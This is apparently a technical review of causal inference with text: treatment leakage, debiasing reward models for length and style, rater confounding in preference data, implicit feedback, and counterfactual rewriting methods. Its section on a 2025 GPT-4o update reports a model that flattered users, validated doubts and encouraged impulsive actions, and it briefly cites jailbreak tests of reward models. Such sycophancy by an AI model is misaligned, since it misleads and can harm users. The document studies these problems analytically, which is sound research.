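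The penalty can also increase bias. In the setting with a numerical outcome and strong confounding, the bias was −0.022 with a fixed penalty weight of 300 and 0.245 with a weight of 1,000. Both weights put every score in the moderate range, so an analyst who checked only overlap couldn't have told which estimate was more biased.

This comparison probably favours masking, because the researchers took the simulated confounders, such as whether a product was a supplement or a razor, from the masked text. Hiding the treatment words therefore could not hide a confounder. In real reviews, "hated" might also reveal something else that matters to readers, such as how carefully the reviewer writes, and masking would hide that too. Masking also needs a list of treatment words, and people can be courteous or humble without using any particular word.

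The researchers then used masking to test whether hedging affects how promptly companies respond to complaints in the US consumer finance database. The unadjusted difference was −3.3 percentage points, and masking reduced it to −0.6, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 2.3. The TI estimates were also indistinguishable from zero. TextCause gave −2.2, and its interval excluded zero. The researchers suspect that TextCause adjusted inadequately, and they conclude that hedging has no effect.

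How they selected the complaints weakens that conclusion. They matched each complaint that got a late response with the most similar one that got a timely response, and kept the 4,000 closest pairs. If the complaints in each pair had been identical, hedging could not have been related to timeliness. Close matching therefore pushes the result towards zero before any model is applied. Gui and Veitch studied politeness in the same database and found that adjustment turned a difference of −3.8 points into an effect of +20 points. Hedging and politeness are different features, so the results don't contradict each other, but nobody knows the true effect of either.

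### Subtracting the treatment from the representation

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generate new texts instead of studying existing ones. They use a sparse autoencoder to find a feature inside a language model, then strengthen that feature while the model writes, a technique called steering. Steering can have large side effects. In one example, a model replied to a resident who wanted to ban leaf blowers. The reply supported the ban when the feature for insults was at its lowest setting, argued against the ban at a middle setting, and mocked the resident at the highest. If readers liked the replies less as the setting rose, we couldn't tell whether they disliked the insults or the opinion.

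The researchers therefore adjust for a numerical representation of each text. They compare texts in the top and bottom fifths for the steered feature, but the raw representations predict almost perfectly which group a text belongs to. To reduce this leakage, they residualise the representation, which means they predict each number in it from the treatment and keep only the prediction error. They also try dropping the representation's first principal component, the direction in which the texts vary most.

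They prove that the bias of an estimate that adjusts for an imperfect representation is at most

2Lδ

Here δ measures how much treated and untreated texts with the same adjusted representation still differ in their other content. L is the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of difference in that content. The paper's proof gives the tighter bound Lδ. In the charity example, mentioning a gift goes with a 20-point higher donation rate, so L is 20. If the representation keeps no information about whether an email mentions a gift, δ is the difference in how often the two groups of emails mention one, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The tighter bound is then 12 points, which equals the gap between the raw difference of 17 and the true effect of 5.

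The bound is therefore correct, but an analyst can't use it to determine whether residualising is safe, because it requires a small δ and δ depends on content that nobody has measured. Residualising can even increase δ by discarding confounders. When the treatment has two values, predicting a number from it means taking the average for each group, so subtracting the prediction is the same operation that made LEACE fail in the email example.

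Feldman and colleagues ran simulations with a true average effect of 5. With the raw representations, the error in the estimated average effect was about 4 for each of the three language models. Residualising reduced it to between 1.2 and 1.6, and dropping the first component reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.2. But they simulated the outcomes from the residualised representations, so nothing that residualising had removed could affect the outcome. The test therefore could not detect the loss of a confounder.

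The design also left little confounding to remove. The residuals average zero in both groups, so in the simulations where outcomes depended on them linearly, the unadjusted difference would have been right on average. The results tables don't report that difference. The simulations do show convincingly that adjusting for a representation that contains the treatment can ruin an estimate.

The main results also exclude features that responded poorly to steering. For these features in the language model Qwen, residualising increased the average error from 1.8 to 379. Dropping the first component was much more stable, with an error of 0.8.

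### The benchmark on the humility texts

Tierney and colleagues tested TextCause and the TI estimator on arguments that some participants had written and others had edited to change only their humility. Comparing the versions gave a trustworthy estimate of the effect of humility. The researchers then selected texts so that respectfulness became a confounder. In a second version of the test, they strengthened the confounding by raising readers' ratings of respectful texts and lowering those of disrespectful ones. They repeated this 100 times for each of six outcomes, including how persuasive and how aggressive a text seemed.

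The simplest representation of a text is a bag of words, which records how often each word appears but not in what order. When confounding was strong, inverse propensity weighting with a bag of words consistently came close to the true effect. Neither language-model method did; TextCause kept estimating an effect of about zero, and the TI estimates resembled the unadjusted difference.

Tierney and colleagues argue that the language models encoded the treatment and so destroyed overlap. That explanation fits TextCause, because a model that stores the effect of humility in its shared representation will estimate that effect as zero. It fits the TI estimator less well. In the reported run, 67% to 85% of its propensity scores were moderate, depending on the outcome, compared with 83% for the bag of words. For persuasiveness, the TI estimator had at least as much overlap as the bag of words and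 still failed. Some of its scores were exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers had to cap them or drop those texts. However, the main problem may be that it missed the confounding, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

The choice of classifier is another reason for caution. The researchers estimated the TI propensity scores with random forests, and *The Confounder Trap* did the same. Random forests are flexible classifiers, and in Gui and Veitch's own tests, two other flexible methods did badly where logistic regression did well. The two benchmarks may therefore underrate the estimator.

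They also disagree about TextCause. Tierney and colleagues say that its published code trains the model to predict the treatment, while *The Confounder Trap* states that this part of the code has zero weight. This difference might explain why TextCause found no effect in one benchmark and stayed close to the unadjusted difference in the other. Training a model to predict the treatment makes it more likely to leak the treatment, but without that training it may ignore confounders it would otherwise have learned.

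Using respectfulness as the confounder adds a further complication, because the participants had learned that respect for other people's views is part of intellectual humility. Editors who made a text humbler probably often made it more respectful too, so the "true" effect may include some effect of respect. In that case, an estimator that adjusted perfectly for respect would look wrong.

The paper's title asks whether a language model can be too large, but the model it tested, DistilBERT, dates from 2019 and has only 66 million parameters. It was fine-tuned on half of each small dataset. The success of the bag of words shows that a simple representation can be enough when the confounder has a recognisable vocabulary, but it doesn't show how a modern model would perform. Newer models don't remove the leakage, though. One of the three representation models that Feldman and colleagues used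 came out in 2025 and is more than four times the size of DistilBERT, and the raw representations still gave away the treatment.

The bag of words was not reliable on its own either. Weighting with word counts found the true effect, but outcome regression with the same counts missed it. Without a benchmark, a researcher would have had no obvious way to tell which estimate to believe.

### Removing length and style from rewards

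Developers of reward models often want to remove a feature too, because they suspect that a model rewards length or formatting for its own sake. They try to subtract that influence and keep the rest of the score. If the feature also signals quality, subtracting its influence can remove information about quality, as can happen with LEACE.

The ODIN method (Chen et al., 2024) gives a reward model two heads. Training encourages one head's score to correlate with response length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the first head and use the second to train a policy. Newer work, such as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tries to split the representation itself into a part that should influence the reward and a part that shouldn't.

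Return to the rater who cares only about correctness, in a dataset where 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct. Suppose a reward model has learned this rater's scores perfectly. It has no bias towards length, but its scores are correlated with length because long answers are more often correct. The simplest way to remove the correlation is to subtract the average score for each length:

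| Answer | Original reward | After removing the correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1 | 0.2 |
| Long and wrong | 0 | −0.8 |
| Short and correct | 1 | 0.6 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | −0.4 |

The correction penalises long answers by 0.4, although the rater never wanted such a penalty. Suppose a policy could answer at length and be right 80% of the time, or answer briefly and be right 50% of the time. The original reward is higher on average for the long answers (0.8 against 0.5), but the corrected reward is higher for the short ones (0.1 against 0).

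Some leaderboards of language models make a similar adjustment. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges pairs of answers. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the two models' identities, the difference in answer length and the instruction, and use it to estimate how often a model would win if the lengths were equal. In the same year, Chatbot Arena introduced style control, which adds length and formatting features such as headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry model that produces its rankings.

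These regressions treat length as a covariate and don't force anything to be uncorrelated with it. This is safer if the regression also includes a measure of quality, but usually the only variable representing quality is the model's identity. Suppose model A writes long answers 75% of the time and model B 25% of the time. For both models, 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct, so model A is right 70% of the time and model B 50%. A judge who cares only about correctness, and tosses a coin for ties, prefers model A in 60% of comparisons. But when both answers are the same length, each model wins half the time, so the length-controlled win rate is 50% and shows none of model A's advantage.

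Whether that is a mistake depends, as before, on whether the effect of length should include the value of the extra explanation. If model A is right more often because it writes out its working, users who switched to model B would get fewer correct answers, and we can't tell from the regression whether that loss should count.

In Fein and colleagues' results, some newer reward models seem to have overcorrected after their developers curated the training data against verbosity. But directly removing the influence of length did no harm when the models chose among 64 answers to a maths question. Removing it does little damage when length is only weakly related to quality, which may be the case when one model answers the same question many times.

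Unlike the studies of text effects, reward models compare answers to the same prompt, so the difficulty of the question can't confound the comparison. A developer who removes the correlation between reward and length across all prompts could therefore introduce an error that wasn't in the original comparisons. Measuring the correlation within prompts makes more sense.

Analysts and developers also remove information for different reasons. An analyst who studies humility removes it from the representation to estimate its effect separately, so losing a confounder biases that estimate. A developer discards the effect of length and keeps everything else, so the harm is that the remaining reward undervalues good answers that happen to be long.

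A developer can strip headings and bold text from an answer before a reward model scores it, much as an analyst masks treatment words in a text. Length is harder to hide, because shortening an answer usually removes content.

Removing a feature's influence separately at each level of quality is more promising. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* imposes a similar constraint by erasing a concept within each category of the task instead of across all the data. In the table above, long and short correct answers have the same original reward, as do long and short wrong ones, so this method would remove nothing. If the reward model had also added an undeserved 0.3 to every long answer, comparing answers of equal quality would reveal that 0.3. The masking theorem has the same form, since under it the remaining text can predict the treatment, but only as well as the confounders do.

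However, the developer needs to know how good each answer is. In mathematics or coding, a program can often check this. For open-ended questions, the developer would need quality ratings that length hasn't already influenced.

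## Who writes the prompt and who gives the rating

In many preference datasets, the people who rate the responses also write the prompts, so experts and beginners each judge answers to their own kind of question. Expertise affects both the texts a rater sees and the choice the rater makes, so it can be a confounder, like donor history in the charity's data.

### What a paired comparison cancels

Preference pairs offer some protection that the charity didn't have, because the same rater judges both responses to the same prompt. Let c be 1 for an expert and −1 for a beginner, and let t(y) be 1 if response y is technical and 0 if it is plain. Suppose a rater's score for a response is

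r(x, y) = q(x, y) + m(x, c) + c·t(y)

Here q is the quality that everyone agrees on, and m is anything about the rater and the prompt that raises or lowers both scores equally, such as a generous mood or an interesting question. Subtracting one score from the other gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = q(x, y) − q(x, y′) + c·(t(y) − t(y′))

The m terms cancel, so generous raters and interesting questions can't distort the comparison. The last term remains because it is an interaction, meaning that the value of a technical answer depends on who judges it.

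An invented example shows the damage this can do. Suppose each pair has a technical answer and a plain one of equal quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, experts choose the technical answer 73% of the time and beginners 27%, whatever the question. Half of all raters are experts, but they ask most of the niche questions:

| | Asked by experts | Raters who choose the technical answer |
|---|---|---|
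| Niche questions | 90% | 68% |
| Common questions | 10% | 32% |

A reward model given only the texts will learn to add about 0.78 to the score of technical answers on niche questions and subtract the same amount on common ones. But the type of question doesn't change which answer anyone prefers. If every rater compared the answers to every question, the technical answer would win half the time on both types.

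As long as experts ask most of the niche questions, the bonus predicts well and will please most of the people who ask them. It is wrong for a beginner with a niche question, such as a patient who has just received a rare diagnosis, and it will be wrong for more people if beginners start to ask more of these questions.

A developer who has recorded each rater's expertise can adjust for it if there is overlap, meaning that some beginners ask niche questions and some experts ask common ones.

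### Helpful and harmless raters

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when this overlap disappears. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which each conversation has two possible final replies. Raters chose the more helpful and honest reply in one half of the data and the more harmless reply in the other. The conversations also differ, because people in the harmlessness half were often trying to provoke a harmful reply.

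The original data therefore don't show which reply raters would have chosen under the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with these counterfactual labels added, so they could combine either type of prompt with either objective. A parameter, ρ, controlled how strongly prompt type and objective were associated. At ρ = 1, each objective occurred with only one type of prompt.

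The study compared three reward models. The base model used one network for all raters, and the multihead model had a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model also had a network that predicted the rater's objective from the representation of the text, and training adjusted the representation to make that prediction fail. This was meant to keep the reward from relying on the type of prompt as a proxy for the objective.

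Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that causally inspired designs can make reward models more robust. But when each type of prompt always went with the same objective in training (ρ = 1), all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. In these cases, a rater judges the type of prompt that had always gone with the other objective.

The reason is that half of the possible combinations are missing:

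| | Rater wants helpfulness | Rater wants harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | In the training data | Missing |
| Provocative request | Missing | In the training data |

A cleaner might ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix and want a helpful answer. If only harmlessness raters judged such questions in training, one reward function could predict that the cleaner would prefer a full answer, and another that they would prefer a refusal. Both could fit every training pair equally well, so the training loss can't distinguish them, however large the network or the dataset.

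A different architecture can only add an assumption, such as that helpfulness means the same thing for both types of request. That may be reasonable, but the data can't confirm it. At ρ = 1, the adversarial approach also can't remove information about the objective from the representation without removing information about the type of prompt, which the reward may depend on.

### When raters simply disagree

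Disagreement among raters isn't confounding in itself. If prompts were assigned to raters at random, a rater's aims would be unrelated to the prompts, but raters would still want different things. A reward model that gives each response a single score has to combine their preferences.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the labelling instructions, or a passing lapse of attention. They prove that if every pair of responses is equally likely to come up and the data are unlimited, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others.

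The Borda count can rank responses in surprising ways. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% and 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% and 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% and 0% | 0.2 |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. Without C, A would win, so the ranking of A and B depends on whether the developer also collected comparisons with C, an answer that nobody likes best. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

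Choices also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per user on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model will give lower scores to responses that mention it.

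If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4 and leaving out the grant would be better. The raters' choices would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Randomising the prompts wouldn't help, because the comparisons would still not show how strong people's preferences are. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when the hidden context acts like random noise that affects every response in the same way.

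They also trained reward models on HH-RLHF and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply:

| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their alternative method predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. When the two objectives conflict, the range should be wide. In the better of two versions, ranking responses by the low end of the range reduced the preference for harmful replies from 25.1% to 13.4%, with accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%. Developers often have no record of which objective each rater followed, and the method doesn't require one.

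The two halves of HH-RLHF also contain different types of prompt, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement. A model trained on both halves can partly infer the objective from the request. Jailbreaks may be difficult for it because they disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one.

### Ratings from ordinary use

Paid comparisons are expensive, while a popular chatbot collects clicks, copies and thumbs-up ratings at almost no cost. Most of these signals concern a single response, so the m term no longer cancels. *How People Use ChatGPT*, as quoted in National Review, found that users consistently gave better ratings when asking for information or advice. Those answers may have been better, or users may rate answers to such requests more generously. The ratings alone don't distinguish these explanations, so a model trained directly on them may learn to reward the type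 of request.

Users also decide whether to leave a rating, and the interface influences that decision. *Constraining Participation* (2024) examines how ChatGPT's feedback features shape what users contribute. Suppose 1,000 people receive an answer and 600 of them like it. If 5% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the developer sees 30 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down, an approval rate of 27% instead of 60%.

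In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues treat learning from such feedback as a causal problem and correct for both selection and noise. The standard correction for selection is the inverse propensity weighting described earlier, where the propensity score is the probability of leaving a rating. In the example, dividing the number of ratings in each group by that probability gives 30/0.05 = 600 and 80/0.2 = 400, which restores the true 60%.

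But the developer has to know those two probabilities, and the users who left no rating haven't revealed whether they were satisfied. A model that uses only the text to predict whether a user leaves a rating would give every user the same probability, 110 in 1,000. All 110 ratings would then get the same weight, and the estimate would stay at 27%. Weighting alone can't correct for selection by the opinion the developer is trying to measure, because it corrects only for characteristics the developer has recorded for everyone, such as the type of task.

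Noise means that some ratings are wrong, perhaps because a user pressed the wrong button. Let μ be the probability that a user who likes an answer gives it a thumbs down, and ν the probability that a user who dislikes it gives it a thumbs up. Then

true approval = (observed approval − ν)/(1 − μ − ν)

A developer can build the same correction into the training loss, so that the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on error-free ratings. The result depends heavily on the error rates. If observed approval is 60%, true approval is 57% when μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.2, but 86% when μ = 0.3 and ν = 0. *CleanRM* (2026) states that developers generally can't identify these rates from noisy feedback alone, so it assumes they also have a small set of reliable ratings.

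Copying is harder to interpret than a rating because there is no button for "I decided not to copy this". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a chatbot's small talk, however much they enjoy it. They assume that a copy requires two things, that the user likes the response and that the user is disposed to act:

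copied = liked × active

where each term is 1 or 0. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to predict liking and another to predict activity. It uses both to interpret each response that nobody copied. Suppose the networks give a response a 60% chance of being liked and its user a 30% chance of being active. The chance of a copy is 18%, so the chance of no copy is 82%. If the user doesn't copy it, the probabilities are:

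- liked, but the user was passive: 0.6 × 0.7/0.82 = 51%
- disliked, and the user was active: 0.4 × 0.3/0.82 = 15%
- disliked, and the user was passive: 0.4 × 0.7/0.82 = 34%

ImplicitRM then trains on this response as 51% liked and 49% disliked, updates both networks, and repeats the process. Treating every uncopied response as disliked would rate such responses much too low.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the training loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct, which is a large assumption. If a response had a 30% chance of being liked and its user had a 60% chance of being active, it would also be copied 18% of the time. The record of copies fits both explanations equally well, so choosing between them requires something besides the data.

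The researchers' tests are encouraging but don't settle this. To imitate copying, they hid most of the information in three datasets with explicit ratings. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% when they treated every uncopied response as disliked. The best competing methods came within about 5 percentage points of ImplicitRM. The simulations followed the formula above exactly and made the chance of acting depend on the true preference. They didn't reproduce the difference between factual questions and small talk that motivated the method. Real users also copy answers they dislike, perhaps to complain about them, and the researchers acknowledge that their model doesn't account for this.

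### Learning from historical records

Many organisations have years of records showing how people responded to texts. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) shows how a language model can learn the wrong lesson from them. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions show the same pattern, and views rise and fall with the scores, so the likely reason is that more people visit the site early in the week.

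Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer posted on a Monday. The voters never saw the phrase, so it can't have affected the scores. He then paired answers to the same question, treated the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained a model on the pairs by direct preference optimisation. The trained model used the word "Happy" in 21.2% of its answers. A model that had only learned to imitate the answers used it in 13.7%, close to the one in seven we would expect to be posted on a Monday.

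Pairing answers to the same question didn't prevent this. It cancelled the effect of the question's popularity, but the two answers could have appeared on different days and collected votes from different people. The cancellation in the earlier formula requires the same rater to judge both responses under the same conditions.

Historical records can still be useful. Loghmani also used data from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. To imitate ordinary records, he kept one headline from each test and discarded the others. He then measured how well models picked the more successful headline in new tests. The model trained on the full experiments had an AUC of 0.82, and the one trained on the imitation records had 0.74, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Confounding may not explain the whole gap, because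 the second model also had only about 26% as many training headlines.

In the Upworthy test, Loghmani used a penalty to limit how closely the model fitted its training data. Validation on the historical records favoured a penalty of 18,000, but 50,000 worked best on the experiments. Click rates varied from month to month, partly because the audience and the news changed. Learning these monthly patterns improved the model's score on the records but did not help it choose between two headlines for the same story. A company without experiments could not have discovered that the larger penalty worked better.

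Loghmani's proposed remedy, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a recorded confounder contributes to the outcome and subtracts that contribution before training. He tested it on sports headlines with simulated outcomes, each equal to the headline's positivity plus 0.1 times the topic's popularity, plus noise. In the harder version, popularity fell by 10.5 points for each one-point rise in positivity. The resulting indirect effect of −1.05 slightly more than cancelled the direct effect of 1, so positive headlines appeared to have no advantage.

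A language model trained on the uncorrected outcomes wrote headlines with an average positivity of 0.49, little better than the 0.48 of a model that only imitated existing headlines. Giving the reward model the popularity figures raised this to 0.52 at most. DeconfoundLM reached 0.85, close to the 0.88 from training on positivity itself with some noise added.

This is a strong result for a measured confounder whose effect adds to that of the text. DeconfoundLM also relied on an instrumental variable, something that affects the confounder but has no separate connection with the outcome, and real records may not contain one. Another danger is subtracting too much, as it was with length. Loghmani notes that Upworthy's monthly click rates may have changed partly because its editors changed. If better editors wrote better headlines in some months, removing the effect of the month would remove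 some of the quality too.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable responses, and believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

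The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't prove that training on user ratings causes sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change may have played a part. Neither account reports a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, which we would need to isolate their effect. We also can't tell whether users in general preferred agreement or whether those who liked it were more likely to leave a rating.

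The episode does show that user approval can miss a serious problem. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. The results and most of the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

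Random assignment in an A/B test removes confounding by the type of user, but it can't make immediate approval a good measure of whether a chatbot is good for people. If users really did like the flattering model at first, a perfectly randomised experiment would have measured that accurately, and OpenAI would still have made the wrong decision.

### Sending prompts to raters at random

A developer can remedy confounding between prompts and raters by collecting prompts from one group of people and sending each prompt, with its two responses, to a randomly chosen rater. In the example of experts and beginners, the technical answer would then win half the time on both types of question, so the reward model would not learn a false connection between niche questions and technical answers.

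Randomising could make the chatbot worse for its current users. The confounded model gives technical answers to niche questions, and 68% of the people who ask those questions would choose technical answers. The randomised model favours neither style, so it would please about half of them. Randomising is useful mainly when the developer also records who the raters are or what they want, because it then supplies the missing combinations of rater and prompt.

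It also means that the rater isn't the person who asked the question. A rater new to tax law may be unable to tell which of two answers is correct, and an expert may not know what confused the beginner who asked. Detailed instructions can help, but then the rating partly measures how well the rater follows instructions. Hiring raters who can judge any prompt is expensive, and so is having raters study unfamiliar material.

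A developer could assign only some of the prompts to raters at random. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 ratings, half from experts who ask only niche questions and half from beginners who ask only common ones. Reassigning 1,000 of the prompts at random would give about 250 ratings of niche answers by beginners and 250 of common answers by experts. Each group is large enough to estimate how often its raters choose the technical answer, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. But 250 ratings by beginners are far too few to teach a reward model everything else they want from an answer to a niche question.

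## Rewriting texts so that only one feature changes

Assigning prompts to raters at random breaks the link between raters and texts, but the features of the texts remain correlated with each other. Researchers who try to separate those features by adjustment need comparable texts and a representation that captures the confounders without revealing the treatment. They can avoid both requirements by rewriting a text to change one feature and testing whether people respond differently to the new version. Such rewriting is difficult because changing one feature of a text usually changes others.

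### Writers, editors and evaluators

Tierney and colleagues used this method to study humble political arguments, with three groups of participants. Writers gave their opinions on gun control, climate change or immigration. Some were told to be intellectually humble, which meant respecting other views, considering counterarguments and admitting the limits of their own knowledge. Others were told not to be. They produced 176 humble texts and 167 that weren't. Editors then reversed the humility of each text while trying to keep everything else the same, including the typos. Evaluators rated the texts on five-point scales.

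Participants first had to identify humble statements correctly and highlight the words that made them humble. These practice statements were on a different topic from the one participants would work on, so that participants couldn't copy them. In the gun-control argument quoted earlier, an editor kept the phrase "weapons of murder" but wrote that guns "can be" such weapons, and added "I'm no expert".

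For each original text i, let Hᵢ be the average rating of its humble versions and Nᵢ the average rating of its other versions. The estimated effect of humility is

the average of Hᵢ − Nᵢ over all the original texts

Suppose a blunt argument has an aggression rating of 3, and its two humble edits have ratings of 2.0 and 2.6. The edits average 2.3, so the difference for that argument is 2.3 − 3 = −0.7. The topic and line of argument can't explain this difference, because all three versions share them.

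Comparing each original with its own edits works even if some texts get more edits than others. Suppose every original gets one edit, except that humble gun-control texts get four. If half the originals on each topic are humble, then two in seven gun-control texts, counting both originals and edits, would be humble, compared with half the texts on other topics. Topic would then confound a comparison of all the humble texts with all the blunt ones, but not the comparison of each original with its own edits.

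Tierney and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if texts are assigned to evaluators at random and each edit reverses the treatment without changing anything else that matters to readers. They don't need to list those other features. Every text has a counterpart with the opposite treatment, so overlap holds by construction.

The experiment collected 6,994 evaluations of 1,830 texts from 1,400 evaluators. After the researchers removed failed edits, 6,195 evaluations of 1,682 texts remained:

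| Rating | Effect of humble wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −0.57 | 0.06 |
| Informative | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Persuasive to the evaluator | −0.16 | 0.07 |
| Persuasive to someone undecided | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Well articulated | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Writer would be enjoyable to talk to | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Humble arguments clearly seemed less aggressive. They also seemed less informative and less persuasive, which the researchers describe as an apparent paradox because earlier work had recommended humility to reduce polarisation. But these two effects are small, and each has a p-value of about 0.02. With six outcomes, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.008, which neither effect meets.

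To find failed edits, the researchers taught evaluators about intellectual humility after the main task and had them score further texts for it from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped the texts whose humility had moved in the wrong direction (5.95%), then the 4.74% of originals left with no valid edit.

This audit checks that humility changed, but not that everything else stayed the same. In the gun-control argument, the edit turned a demand for action "immediately" into a request for action "soon". If readers found the edited version less persuasive, they may have been reacting to the weaker demand. One could count the weaker demand as part of humility, but then the experiment measures the effect of a broader treatment. Anyone can at least read the two versions and judge whether something else changed, which isn't possible with a list of numbers from a language model. Evaluators could also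 score both versions for urgency, or for any other feature somebody thinks to check.

Editing might also introduce other changes, such as clumsy phrasing. If these lowered the rating of every edited text by 0.2, the estimated effect of humility would be 0.2 too high for originals that were humble and 0.2 too low for those that weren't. With 176 originals of one kind and 167 of the other, these errors would nearly cancel, leaving a bias of about 0.005. If an experiment edited texts in only one direction, the bias would be the full 0.2.

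A developer could use the same design for preference data, by having editors change one feature of a response and asking raters to choose between the versions. The task would be less natural than the one in the humility experiment, where evaluators rated each text separately, because a feature stands out more when it is the main difference between two responses. The design also takes a lot of work, since studying humility alone took well over a thousand edits and a developer may suspect that a reward model has dozens of biases.

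### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues replace the editors with a language model and the evaluators with the reward model under study. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60. But a language model tends to correct typos and tidy the formatting even when instructed to change nothing else. If the reward model scores tidy text higher, the rewritten version will get a higher score whatever feature the researchers wanted to change.

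An invented example shows how the method deals with this. A reward model gives 1.0 to a blunt answer and would give 1.2 to a courteous answer that was otherwise identical, so the effect of courtesy is 0.2. The rewriter also tidies whatever it rewrites, which adds 0.3 to the score:

| Comparison | Courteous version | Blunt version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rewriting | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
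| Blunt original, rewritten once | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Courteous original, rewritten once | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Either original, rewritten twice | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

With a single rewrite, only one of the two versions is tidy. RATE rewrites the blunt answer to be courteous, then rewrites that version to be blunt again, and compares the two rewrites. Both are tidy, so the 0.3 for tidiness cancels, leaving 0.2. Averaging the differences from single rewrites would also give 0.2 if half of the originals were blunt, as with the human editors, but it would give 0.38 if 80% were blunt.

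The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the reward whether or not the text has the feature. Suppose the rewriter is more thorough when making an answer courteous than when making it blunt, so its side effects add 0.3 to the reward in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The two rewrites then score 1.5 and 1.1, and the RATE estimate is 0.4, twice the true effect. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under these assumptions, but they present the proof only as evidence that the approach can work.

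The RATE paper includes one example where the method works well and one where it works less well, both scored by the reward model ArmoRM. In the first, a short answer about video games, written mostly in lower case, scored 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening that rewrite gave 0.147. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that length added 0.038, but RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 0.007, so most of the improvement probably came from tidier writing. In the second example, an answer labelled as negative in sentiment called bouillabaisse "one great example" of a seafood soup. It scored 0.100, the positive rewrite scored 0.102, and the rewrite back to negative, which called the soup disappointing, scored 0.051. RATE therefore found a positive effect of 0.052 where the single rewrite found almost none, because the second rewrite had introduced criticism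 that wasn't in the original.

Length is especially likely to violate the first assumption. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used RATE to create their controlled pairs, illustrate padding with an answer about exercise. The short version mentions stronger muscles, while the long one refers to "muscular fortification through resistance training" and recommends at least 30 minutes of activity a day. The padding adds jargon and some advice, and shortening the answer would probably remove both, so their effects wouldn't cancel. RATE would then measure the effect of whatever the rewriter does when asked for a longer answer. Reber and colleagues accept that the instructions partly define the feature, and they recommend reading the rewrites and refining the instructions. In their early attempts, the model sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it.

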